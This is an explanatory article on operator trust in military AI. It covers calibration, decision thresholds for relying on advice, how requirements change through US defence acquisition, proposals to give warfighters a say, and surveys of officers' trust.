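# Operator trust in military and government AI: from developers' trustworthiness requirements to justified reliance

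## Trustworthiness, trust and justified confidence

Armed forces and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in images, sort intelligence, steer vehicles and recommend actions. Research on operator trust examines whether the people who use these systems on missions believe the output, act on it, and have good grounds for doing so. This research goes back to autopilots and automated factories. Researchers now also have to account for machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data and its developers often cannot predict how it will handle an unfamiliar scene.

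In a hypothetical case, an operator at a surveillance console sees a box appear around a vehicle on her screen, labelled "missile launcher" with a confidence of 92 per cent. She has perhaps ten seconds to either accept the identification and pass it on, or check it against a second sensor and risk losing the vehicle behind a building. She did not build the system, she has not read its test results, and the light is poor. Such time pressure is a current concern. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate its results. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, which makes that person's judgement the last check before a strike.

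In everyday use, "trust" can refer to several different things in this scene. Trustworthiness is a property of the system in its setting. It covers how dependably the system identifies launchers and avoids labelling lorries as launchers, and how dependably its intended users use it correctly. Trust is the operator's attitude, her expectation that the system will serve her goals when its failures could hurt her. Reliance is her observable behaviour, in this case pressing "accept". Assurance concerns the authority who allowed her unit to use the system. That authority needed justified confidence that the system was trustworthy enough for this use, meaning confidence based on evidence that fits the decision.

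The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, separates trustworthiness from trust in much the same way. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats trust as a human feature that varies from person to person and trustworthiness as a system feature that testers can measure more objectively. It lists effective performance first among the things a trustworthy system needs, followed by safety, security, reliability, the ability to report problems the system cannot handle, and a means for people to take control when something goes wrong. The guidebook covers machines that act physically and leaves out pure decision aids, but the distinction applies to them too.

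Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes trust as an attitude informed by beliefs about a system. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because engaging it takes longer than she has. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes experiments with simulated emergencies in which people followed a robot guide they had already seen make dangerous mistakes. It adds that an overloaded operator may accept a machine's output because she has no capacity left to question it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes a willingness to be vulnerable from the act of following advice. A log of accepted recommendations therefore records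 reliance but doesn't show what the operator believed.

### Three criteria for a trustworthy system

The most useful working definition of trustworthiness in the defence literature comes from David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

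1. With correct use, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. With correct use, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

Developers' test reports usually cover the first two conditions. The condition on users changes what counts as a good system, because software can satisfy the others and still fail in service. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at that kind of monitoring, so the car cannot be trustworthy however well it drives the rest of the time. He also cites software for reading medical images. It improved doctors' detection of cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave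 differently when they know they are in an experiment.

The same problem arises in missile defence, where requiring a person to approve each engagement does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that operators may have too little time to respond effectively to an incoming munition, and may instead trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all.

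Tate's definition makes correct use part of trustworthiness, so the same software can be trustworthy with one crew and untrustworthy with another. This is awkward for buyers, because a contractor delivers only the software. Razin and Alexander accept this variation, treating trustworthiness as a property of the system that changes with the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. The DoD guidebook does not go that far. Under its guidance, test teams evaluate whether the interfaces let people understand the system, while military leaders manage differences in experience, education and personality. This division of labour is practical, but an interface can pass its test with one group of users and fail with the next, and no single office has to close that gap.

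### Why design and testing cannot build trust in

Tate wrote partly in response to company executives and researchers who had started saying that developers should "build in" trust. He thinks they are wrong about any kind of trust that matters.

His argument starts with the several parties whose trust is at stake. A vendor wants to know that a product will be profitable and its liability tolerable. A regulator wants the product to comply with the law, and the public wants reassurance about its social effects. No single measure of trust would satisfy them all, and evidence that persuades one party may be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on board, which might sway passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

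He then considers how trust might be built into a system. Those who want to do this usually propose transparency or explanations, and assume that the right kind of openness will produce the right kind of trust. But the explanation that helps an operator decide when to rely on a system will generally differ from the one that helps a regulator approve it. An operator's trust also changes as she watches the system work, grows familiar with it and hears about it from others, and much of that happens after the designers have finished. Finding the procedures and displays that lead to appropriate trust takes trial and error with users, so designers can't build in trust by themselves the way a maker can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch.

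Good design is still necessary. Tate grants that the way people and machines interact is built into the hardware and software, and that later changes to training or screens generally cannot fix a bad concept.

He criticised, among others, *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The passage he quotes describes research on building trust into systems through features such as explainability and robustness. Yet the same brief concludes that such features are necessary but not sufficient, and that research on human attitudes has to complement them. The two sides largely agree on the engineering, but their dispute over wording still matters in practice, because people who run research programmes have little reason to fund anything beyond technical features if they believe those features bring trust with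 them. Konaev and colleagues also found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly, and that the defence research community favoured technical features.

For military use, the most important distinction is between what the commander needs and what the operator needs. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz propose that testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Tate responds that these are two different needs. The commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The level of confidence required depends on the risks and benefits, and the claim that it has been met is usually made in an assurance case, an explicit argument backed by evidence.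 The operator needs appropriate reliance, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as test evidence. A commander may be right to authorise a system that correctly identifies 96 vehicles in 100, but the operator still has to deal with the other four without knowing from the authorisation which they are.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See aim for calibration, a match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do, rather than for as much trust as possible. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the system's capability, leads people to use automation where it fails. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability, which Lee and See call distrust, or undertrust, leads people to reject automation that would have helped.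 Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits they could have brought.

A person's trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the system's performance barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the console's vehicle detection but not its labels, and might trust the labels more at noon than at dusk.

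The Patriot air and missile defence system shows what happens when trust is too general. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Konaev and colleagues recount that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and the system engaged within seconds because it was in automatic mode. Razin and Alexander say that the operators had the time and means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but had been trained to trust the system. Pre-war testing had used a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war. Many other factors contributed to the shootdowns. But Patriot's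 record against missiles was good evidence that it could intercept them, not that it could tell them from friendly jets.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false automated fire warning, even though the other engine readings were normal. The pilots also missed 55 per cent of the incorrect data and other failures that the automation did not flag, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The sample was small and the automation was much simpler than a modern learned model, so the percentages do not transfer to current systems.

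Military cases of undertrust leave less evidence than cases of overtrust, because ignoring a useful tool rarely causes an accident. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in tests by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency who switched off an AI assistant before it could support the flight. This was undertrust only if the assistant would have helped, which nobody could find out once it was off.

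Razin and Alexander see the research converging on three bases of trust. The user expects the system to be competent at the task (capability), to keep to the norms, laws and ethics the user holds to (integrity), and to support the user's own goal (benevolence). Lee and See's scheme for automation has three parallel bases, which are performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Software has no goodwill, so in practice benevolence depends on whether the designers' purpose fits the mission and whether anyone has explained that purpose to the operator. The bases matter for calibration because trust that depends on only one of them tends to be fragile. For example, an operator who knows only that the labels have been right so far has little reason to keep trusting the system after the first wrong one.

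### When an operator should rely

Calibration describes an attitude, but the operator has to decide whether to act on the advice. A short calculation gives the point at which acting on it becomes worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that the recommendation is correct. Accepting correct advice gains B, and accepting wrong advice costs C. Setting the advice aside and acting alone yields H on average, after allowing for the operator's own mistakes and the time she spends. Accepting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and she should rely when

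pB − (1 − p)C > H, which rearranges to p > (H + C)/(B + C).

With B = 1, C = 9 and H = 0.5, the threshold is 9.5/10, or 0.95. Even if the 92 per cent on the operator's screen is accurate, it is below the threshold, so accepting would be worth 0.20 on average, compared with 0.5 for acting alone. The threshold depends on the stakes and on the value of acting alone.

| Illustrative case (B = 1 throughout) | C | H | Rely when p exceeds |
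|---|---|---|---|
| The label only points a camera | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A wrong label wastes a scarce weapon | 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| A wrong label may kill bystanders | 99 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| A missile is incoming and acting alone usually fails | 9 | −4 | 0.50 |

A system can therefore deserve reliance for one task and not for another within the same hour, even though its reliability hasn't changed. As the last row shows, missile defence crews hand so much to automation because their alternative is poor, and even mediocre advice can be better.

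The table holds H fixed while C rises, which suits a safe fallback such as holding fire, because its value does not fall when a mistaken strike would do more harm. If the operator must make the identification herself, her own errors would do more harm too. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models this case. The person is right with probability a, solving the task takes effort λ, and a wrong decision carries a penalty β whoever made it. She should accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), which is the rule above with B = 1, C = β and H = a − (1 − a)β − λ. If she is right 98 per cent of the time and checking takes effort 0.3, her threshold is 0.95 at β = 9. It rises only to 0.977 at β = 99 and never exceeds her own accuracy, however large β becomes.

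If checking takes no time or effort, the rule is to follow whichever of the two, operator or machine, is more likely to be right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives this version and shows how incentives lead people away from it. When an employer penalises visible reliance on AI, workers ignore advice that would have made them more accurate. When the employer rewards it, they accept advice that makes them less accurate. A unit that treats a machine's error as a worse offence than an operator's own error should expect its logs to show operators relying on the system too little, whatever they privately think of it.

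The value used for p has to be the system's reliability in the present conditions, which can be far below the system's own confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force target recognition program. Analysts first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent while its confidence was 90 per cent, which Simpson blamed on the training data. An operator who used 0.9 for p would have accepted advice that was wrong about three times in four, although even the low-stakes camera task in the table requires a p of 0.75.

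The same problem occurs in a milder form when accuracy is averaged across conditions. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 79 per cent in dust, and nine missions in ten take place in clear air. Its average accuracy is 97 per cent, which is above the 0.95 threshold. The operator should not rely on it in dust, but she cannot tell that from the average.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge reliance by the outcome or by what the person could have known. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a common definition, under which appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Accepting everything from an accurate system then counts as mere compliance. Under the threshold rule, however, if p is 0.97 every time and nothing on the screen separates good labels from bad, accepting all of them is the best policy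 available, even with three errors in a hundred. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the common definition mixes up two failures, which are following the system too often or too rarely overall, and following it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. Separating them is the better guide for military use because they have different remedies. Accurate reliability figures can correct the overall rate, but choosing the right occasions requires some visible sign of when the system is weak.

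The rule also treats accepting the advice and acting alone as fixed options, but advice changes what people go on to check. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who receives AI advice and then chooses what further information to pay for. In some conditions, the advice changes her search so much that her final decision gets worse on average. For example, an operator who sees a confident label might skip the second sensor she would otherwise have consulted. The result is theoretical, and how often this effect occurs in the field is an open question.

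### Who holds the evidence

The operator needs to know p for today's conditions, and several other people have some of the information needed to estimate it. The developer, usually a company, trains the model and knows what was and wasn't in the training data. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, which is a different aim from calibrating it. The programme office is the government team that sets the requirements, buys the system and manages its updates.

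Testers do most of the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that produces evidence about a system. In developmental testing, they compare the system with its specifications while it is still being built. In operational testing, typical users work with it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The authorising commander uses the results to decide where and for what purposes units may use the system. Tate compares the current state of TEVV to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

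Fielding delivers the system to units, where it reaches the operator. Razin and Alexander argue that she has less need than a tester to know how the algorithm works, and more need to know what the designers meant it to do and when she can expect it to do so. She is also the only one of these people who can see the conditions on the day, such as dust.

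## Why developers and operators work to different standards

A military requirement begins with people who have a problem in the field, and it passes through several offices before they receive a finished system. Each office has its own job and its own way of telling when that job is done. The crew of the surveillance console might need to find mobile missile launchers before they drive off. The system would have to work at dusk, in dust, and over a radio link the enemy is jamming, without so many false alarms that the crew stops looking. The table follows this invented requirement through US acquisition.

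| Stage | Who decides | What the requirement has become | What they count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission need | The unit and its commander | Find launchers in time to act, at dusk and in dust | Fewer launchers escape |
| Written requirement | The service's requirements staff | "Reliably identify launchers in all relevant conditions" | Every office signs the text and the budget includes it |
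| Contract specification | The programme office and its contracting officer | Find 95 per cent of launchers and mislabel at most 5 per cent of other vehicles, on an agreed set of images | The vendor can price it and the government can enforce it |
| Developmental test | Engineers from the vendor and the government | The same two percentages, on images the model has not seen | The measured figures meet the specification |
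| Operational test | The service's test organisation | Typical crews find launchers on a range | The crews complete the mission |
| Approval | Security and acquisition officials, then the authorising commander | Permission to run on certain networks for certain uses | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| Delivery to a unit | The unit's commander and the operator | A box labelled "missile launcher", 92 per cent | The crew acts on correct labels and catches wrong ones |

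### What drops out at each handover

In this example, the dusk and the dust are the first details lost, because requirements staff write for many units at once and replace particular conditions with general words. Everyone can agree to "all relevant conditions", but nobody can test whether a system meets that requirement. The same is true of "reliable", "intuitive" and "trustworthy" until someone adds a task, a type of user, a set of conditions and a threshold. The Pentagon used to define its needs through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, a notoriously slow formal process that it abolished in 2025. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, judges that the old process at least clarified those needs. Without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build and officials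 may not know what to buy.

The contract then turns the need into functions that a vendor can deliver. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Konaev and colleagues' brief, gives the example of self-driving trucks for Army supply convoys. Soldiers need to know what a truck will do when it meets an obstacle. For engineers, that need becomes a system that answers "what-if" queries and explains its behaviour. A contractor could demonstrate both functions without anyone finding out whether a soldier under fire would use them. Little military research dealt with that side of the problem. CSET found the word "trust" in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 military research components on autonomy, and 11 of 287 on AI.

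A system can also meet its contract's specification and still produce labels that are usually wrong on a mission. Suppose the console meets its specification exactly on a test set of 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles. It labels 95 of the launchers correctly and mislabels 5 of the other vehicles as launchers, so a "launcher" label is right 95 per cent of the time. On patrol, perhaps one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles, at the same error rates, the system correctly labels 95 of the 100 launchers but also mislabels 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles, so a "launcher" label is right only 16 per cent of the time. The vendor has met the contract, but the contract never specified how likely a label was to be right on patrol, which is what the operator needed to know.

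Developmental testers check a system against its specification, so they can miss problems the specification doesn't cover. Smith (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, recalls a small experiment at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in which a model trained to identify tanks in lush green terrain was no use in a desert. The model would have passed a test based on a specification that didn't mention terrain. Razin and Alexander add that a system may do something with 93 per cent accuracy and still be unsuitable, because it isn't doing what the operator thinks it is, or what she needs.

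Typical users first try a system at the operational test, which US law requires. By then the design is largely settled and much of the money spent, so an operator who finds the concept wrong can usually get only the screens changed. Operators can also wait years for a system. Steckler traces the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, from an urgent operational request in 2011 to a first flight in 2013 and clearance for operations in 2019. Few of the sailors who needed it in 2011 can still have been in the same jobs by 2019, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up.

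The approval process adds further standards. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that an authority to operate, the security clearance that lets software run on a military network, routinely takes three to six months or longer. In the Army, clearance for an office network doesn't carry over to the field. Each service also sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Air Force certified an AI tool that predicts engine failures, the Navy would not even have to read the evidence before testing the tool for ship turbines. Some of that caution is sensible because ships differ from aircraft, but separate standards may also keep evidence the government has already paid for from ever reaching the next user.

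A programme can fail even when equipment arrives, if units aren't told how to use it. The Replicator Initiative, launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. According to Steckler, it came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received systems without guidance on how to use them. The services had also split the purchase of the Switchblade, one of the initiative's main weapons, between two offices, one for the aircraft and one for the munition it carries.

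### Classification, vendors' control and vendors' incentives

Secrecy rules prevent people from passing on some information at a handover. A vendor's engineers may lack the clearance to see the missions on which their model failed, and a unit using it may lack the clearance to read about the model's weaknesses. Much of the military's data is also in no state to share. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for delivering trusted AI, who said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

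Vendors, in turn, withhold the workings of their models. Testers rarely have access to the code and model parameters, as Razin and Alexander note, so they have to judge a system by its outputs. Courtney writes that the government often buys AI on commercial licence terms, which can restrict a product to particular programmes, users or environments. Another unit may then need a legal review before it can use the model. The DoD's testing manual requires test data independent of the vendor's training data, which protects against inflated scores. But when one service takes over another's model, its testers may first have to relabel and reformat their own data.

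This control is more worrying because vendors have an interest in maximising trust. Razin and Alexander give the example of Tesla. In early 2022 it was the company people trusted most to develop safe autonomous vehicles, yet its cars accounted for 91 per cent of crashes involving self-driving technology. The share partly reflects how many Teslas were on the road, but Razin and Alexander argue that this does not explain all of it, and that bringing drivers' trust into line with the cars' abilities would probably have reduced the company's sales. A defence contractor has a similar reason to prefer enthusiastic users to well-informed ones when its next order depends on demand from units.

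Government sponsors also have a stake in a programme's success, so they may share a vendor's optimism rather than correct it. According to Razin and Alexander, leaders under pressure to make a programme succeed often respond to repeated failure by putting more money into it.

### Plummer's case for the operator

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks this chain lets the wrong people define trustworthiness. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes three definitions that compete for money and attention.

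Engineers and programme managers define trustworthy AI by technical assurance. They would spend on laboratory testing, independent verification and resistance to tampering, including data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. Plummer expects this to produce secure but brittle systems or, if assurance can't be achieved, expensive systems that never fully enter service. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers look for explainability, human involvement in decisions and the ability to work with allies' systems. Plummer calls these goals important but thinks spending on them would do more to ensure that someone can take the blame than to win wars. Operators judge a system by whether people adopt it, and would spend on interfaces, field tests and performance in bad conditions.

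For Plummer, the operator's definition is arguably the only one that matters in combat, and the other two should serve it. When they collide, he argues, the Pentagon drifts towards whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review. He offers four questions to keep the operator's standard from becoming a matter of mood:

1. Does the system perform when communications are disrupted, degraded, intermittent or low in bandwidth?
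2. Does it reduce the operator's mental load instead of adding to it?
3. Can people connect it to other command post systems without an engineering degree?
4. When it fails, as it inevitably will, does it do so gracefully or catastrophically?

A system that gets the wrong answers is untrustworthy in his view, however many accreditation stamps it has collected.

Plummer also proposes three reforms. The defence secretary would make the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO), who leads AI adoption across the DoD, a "trust arbiter". The CDAO would report directly to the secretary, settle conflicts between technical, legal and operational definitions, set measures of operator trust, and hold back programmes that had not earned operators' confidence. Congress would require by law an operator trust assessment as a milestone before production or deployment, with assessments starting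 early and repeated. Congress would also give operational units the money and authority to test and adapt AI in the field, with direct feedback to vendors.

His diagnosis fits the chain of handovers well, but he supports it with types of failure, such as radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He doesn't name programmes or count cases. His proposals are also milder than his title suggests. He would weigh the operator assessment against cybersecurity and operational testing, so a favourable verdict from operators wouldn't be enough on its own for a system to pass.

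### What operators can and cannot judge

A crew can answer Plummer's questions about mental load and integration better than anyone else. The question of how a system fails is harder for them, because they may never see it fail badly. None of the four questions covers how often the output is wrong, or whether the operator can tell when it is. A console could work on a jammed link, save effort, integrate easily and degrade gracefully, yet still mislabel one lorry in twenty.

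Adoption is therefore a poor measure of trustworthiness. Suppose two units each receive 100 recommendations from the same system, 80 of them correct. One unit accepts all 100. The other accepts 78 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, and acts alone on the remaining 18. Using the earlier values of 1 for accepting correct advice, −9 for accepting wrong advice and 0.5 for acting alone, the first unit scores 80 − 180 = −100 and the second scores 78 − 36 + 9 = 51. A table of adoption rates would still rank the first unit higher, at 100 per cent against 82, and the vendor would have no reason to object to that ranking.

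The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, is a good test of Plummer's argument. Soldiers used it to fire 26 howitzer missions during a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. Anduril, the lead contractor, reported that they fired within seconds while a crew on the older equipment struggled with delays. But BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quoted an internal Army memo from the same month as Anduril's report. In it, the official responsible for authorising the prototype found that any authorised user could reach all the data regardless of clearance, that no log recorded what users did, and that one outside application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. He concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access undetected.

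Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and the Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of a process that helped find and reduce flaws. Even if all of that is right, the gun crews could not have discovered the problem. Their experience was limited evidence even of ordinary reliability, since a system that fails one mission in twenty has about a 26 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 26) of completing 26 missions without a failure. More missions would narrow that uncertainty, and units could pool their records to catch rarer faults. But no number of successful missions would reveal a security hole, because the adversary chooses when to use it.

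Field testing with soldiers improved NGC2. The Washington Times (2025) described companies adjusting the platform in response to soldiers' feedback at Fort Carson, to a degree with few precedents. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery after trials with two divisions. But Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported in August that the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that the Army was still trying to prove it could secure the platform as fast as it fielded it.

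Plummer is right that operators should be able to stop a system. By Tate's definition, a system is not trustworthy if trained crews can't or won't use it correctly. But a crew's refusal to use a system may still be undertrust, so someone should find out whether the cause is the model, the interface or unfamiliarity before cancelling the system. The engineers are also right that operators can't certify a system alone. Measuring error rates and finding rare failures and hidden vulnerabilities takes instruments, large samples and people paid to attack the system. Lawyers should also have a say, because an unlawful use doesn't become acceptable when a crew finds the system helpful.

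Smith's guidance for Navy buyers comes close to this division. Before a purchase, intended users try the system or a prototype where they normally work, with only a short introduction. They should be able to do the core tasks, interpret the output and tell whether the system is working as expected. If they can't, or if it seems untrustworthy to them, the buyers reject it. Separately, the buyers establish how the vendor trained the model, what its limits are, and how to test its safety controls. Smith designed the guidance for jobs such as forecasting and planning, and excludes weapons, for which a brief trial would be far too little.

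British work gives less support to a single deciding party. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argues that AI in military decision-making needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. They must trust its purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and also the organisation around it, which Balis and O'Neill consider the hardest part. Their research drew on interviews across defence, academia and industry, and concerned command more than individual weapons. Applied to Plummer, it suggests that an arbiter could settle disputes between definitions but could not substitute one group's trust for another's.

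### The barriers in the Carnegie study

Steckler approaches the subject from the other end and considers why the US military is slow to adopt AI at all. His study draws on his own service as an Army aviation officer, published sources, and interviews with people in the DoD, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and academia. He uses autonomous drones as the case study. The method yields detailed accounts of how programmes went wrong, but not how common each problem is, and drones face manufacturing limits that software does not. He sorts the barriers into eight overlapping groups:

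- technical problems, such as models that perform worse on small onboard computers;
- cultural inertia;
- bureaucratic processes;
- political obstacles, including lawmakers who protect older programmes;
- industrial challenges, above all dependence on Chinese components;
- testing and evaluation requirements;
- integration, which includes doctrine, training and operators' trust;
- oversight constraints, meaning the time people take to approve actions.

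The most telling case for operator trust is the Army's attempt, starting in 2014, to pair Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Controlling it from the cockpit was awkward for crews who already had too much to do. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units saw the drone as a "valued asset" while aviation units saw the same aircraft as "just a liability". Some units deployed without their Shadows.

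This information did not move up the chain of command. Junior leaders had few ways to report the problem, and the Army promoted people who persisted and reported success. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme going until 2025. The case strongly supports Plummer's argument that buyers need to hear from operators. It also shows that official enthusiasm can hide the fact that crews don't want a system, so asking units how much they use a system may be a misleading measure of trust.

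A defence official also told Steckler that a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler sees this as an example of how a lack of doctrine and training erodes trust when commanders must decide. It is a single anecdote, and the captain may have been right, because installing an unfamiliar update in the middle of a missile campaign is risky even if the software is good.

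Steckler would keep some barriers. He argues that testing and oversight need modernising, and he criticises the DoD's 2025 cuts to its operational test office. Trials by their users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow functions. A Ukrainian soldier told him that when something fails, "we simply stop using it". That works when failure is visible and the replacement costs a few hundred dollars. For complex systems, Steckler wants closer scrutiny, with specialists who try to deceive sensors and poison training data. He also wants anonymous channels through which service members can report failing equipment.

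### How the January 2026 strategy changes the incentives

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists test and evaluation among the possible blockers to rapid fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and network approvals. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. The CDAO must get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and that speed becomes a primary criterion in buying models. Courtney points out that the present approval process takes three to six months, so it cannot meet the 30-day deadline.

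Users get a larger role. Hegseth defines success as continuous field experimentation, with AI in operators' hands and feedback "within days not years". This answers much of Plummer's complaint that users are involved too late. But under the 30-day rule, an operator who has spent a month learning where a model fails may have to start again with its successor.

The CDAO must establish measures of system usage and mission impact, and future funding decisions will rest mainly on them. Honestly reported usage figures would have exposed the Shadows that units left at home. But they can't be used to tell good reliance from overtrust, and they are much easier to collect than evidence of mission impact. Hegseth also orders a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to switch a system on whether or not it helps. If usage outweighs mission impact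 in funding decisions, the vendor, the programme office and the unit will all benefit from high usage figures.

The strategy does less about information that vendors withhold. New contracts must permit "any lawful use", the kind of term at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and this limits what a vendor can forbid. Programme managers must also obtain enough documentation for other companies to connect their products. Neither provision requires a vendor to disclose what was in the training data or where the model performs badly.

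Of Plummer's three proposals, operator-led field testing has fared best. The CDAO has gained authority to accelerate delivery, but not to arbitrate between definitions of trust. The memorandum contains no operator trust assessment. The Barrier Removal Board could waive an assessment that existed only as policy, but not one required by statute, which is what Plummer wanted. According to Courtney, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a DoD-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethics. That framework could include an operator trust assessment. It is due by June 2027, whereas Hegseth gave the strategy's seven leading projects six months to deliver a first demonstration to users.

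## What service members say they need before relying on AI

Designers of an operator trust assessment first have to find out what makes service members trust a system. Some researchers use a conjoint survey experiment, a method common in political science, to estimate how much each feature matters. Asking service members directly produces a long list, because most people would like a system to be accurate, lawful, easy to override and safe for bystanders. The list doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up for more control, or whether outside oversight would make up for a mediocre test result.

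Each respondent reads descriptions of several hypothetical systems and rates each system. Every description covers the same attributes, such as precision and human control, but a computer randomly picks the value of each attribute, called its level. Maximum precision therefore appears about as often with a fully autonomous system as with one that a person controls. When the researcher compares the average rating of maximum-precision systems with that of moderate-precision ones, the effects of the other attributes roughly cancel out.

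The average rating of every description that contains a given level is that level's marginal mean. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in rating when one attribute moves from a baseline level to another, averaged over the random mix of everything else:

AMCE = mean rating at the new level − mean rating at the baseline level

In an invented case with two attributes, officers rate systems on a scale from 1 to 5:

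| | Human control | Full autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.65 |
| Moderate precision | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.20 |
| Average | 3.60 | 3.25 | |

Maximum precision adds 0.45 points and full autonomy takes away 0.35, although nobody asked the officers to rank the two.

### Nine attributes and about a hundred officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) applied the method to senior US officers. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Many were aged between 36 and 55. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers. Each officer rated nine systems, for a total of over 800 ratings.

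The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an adversary of similar strength. The nine attributes were the platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.25 equals one point on the original scale.

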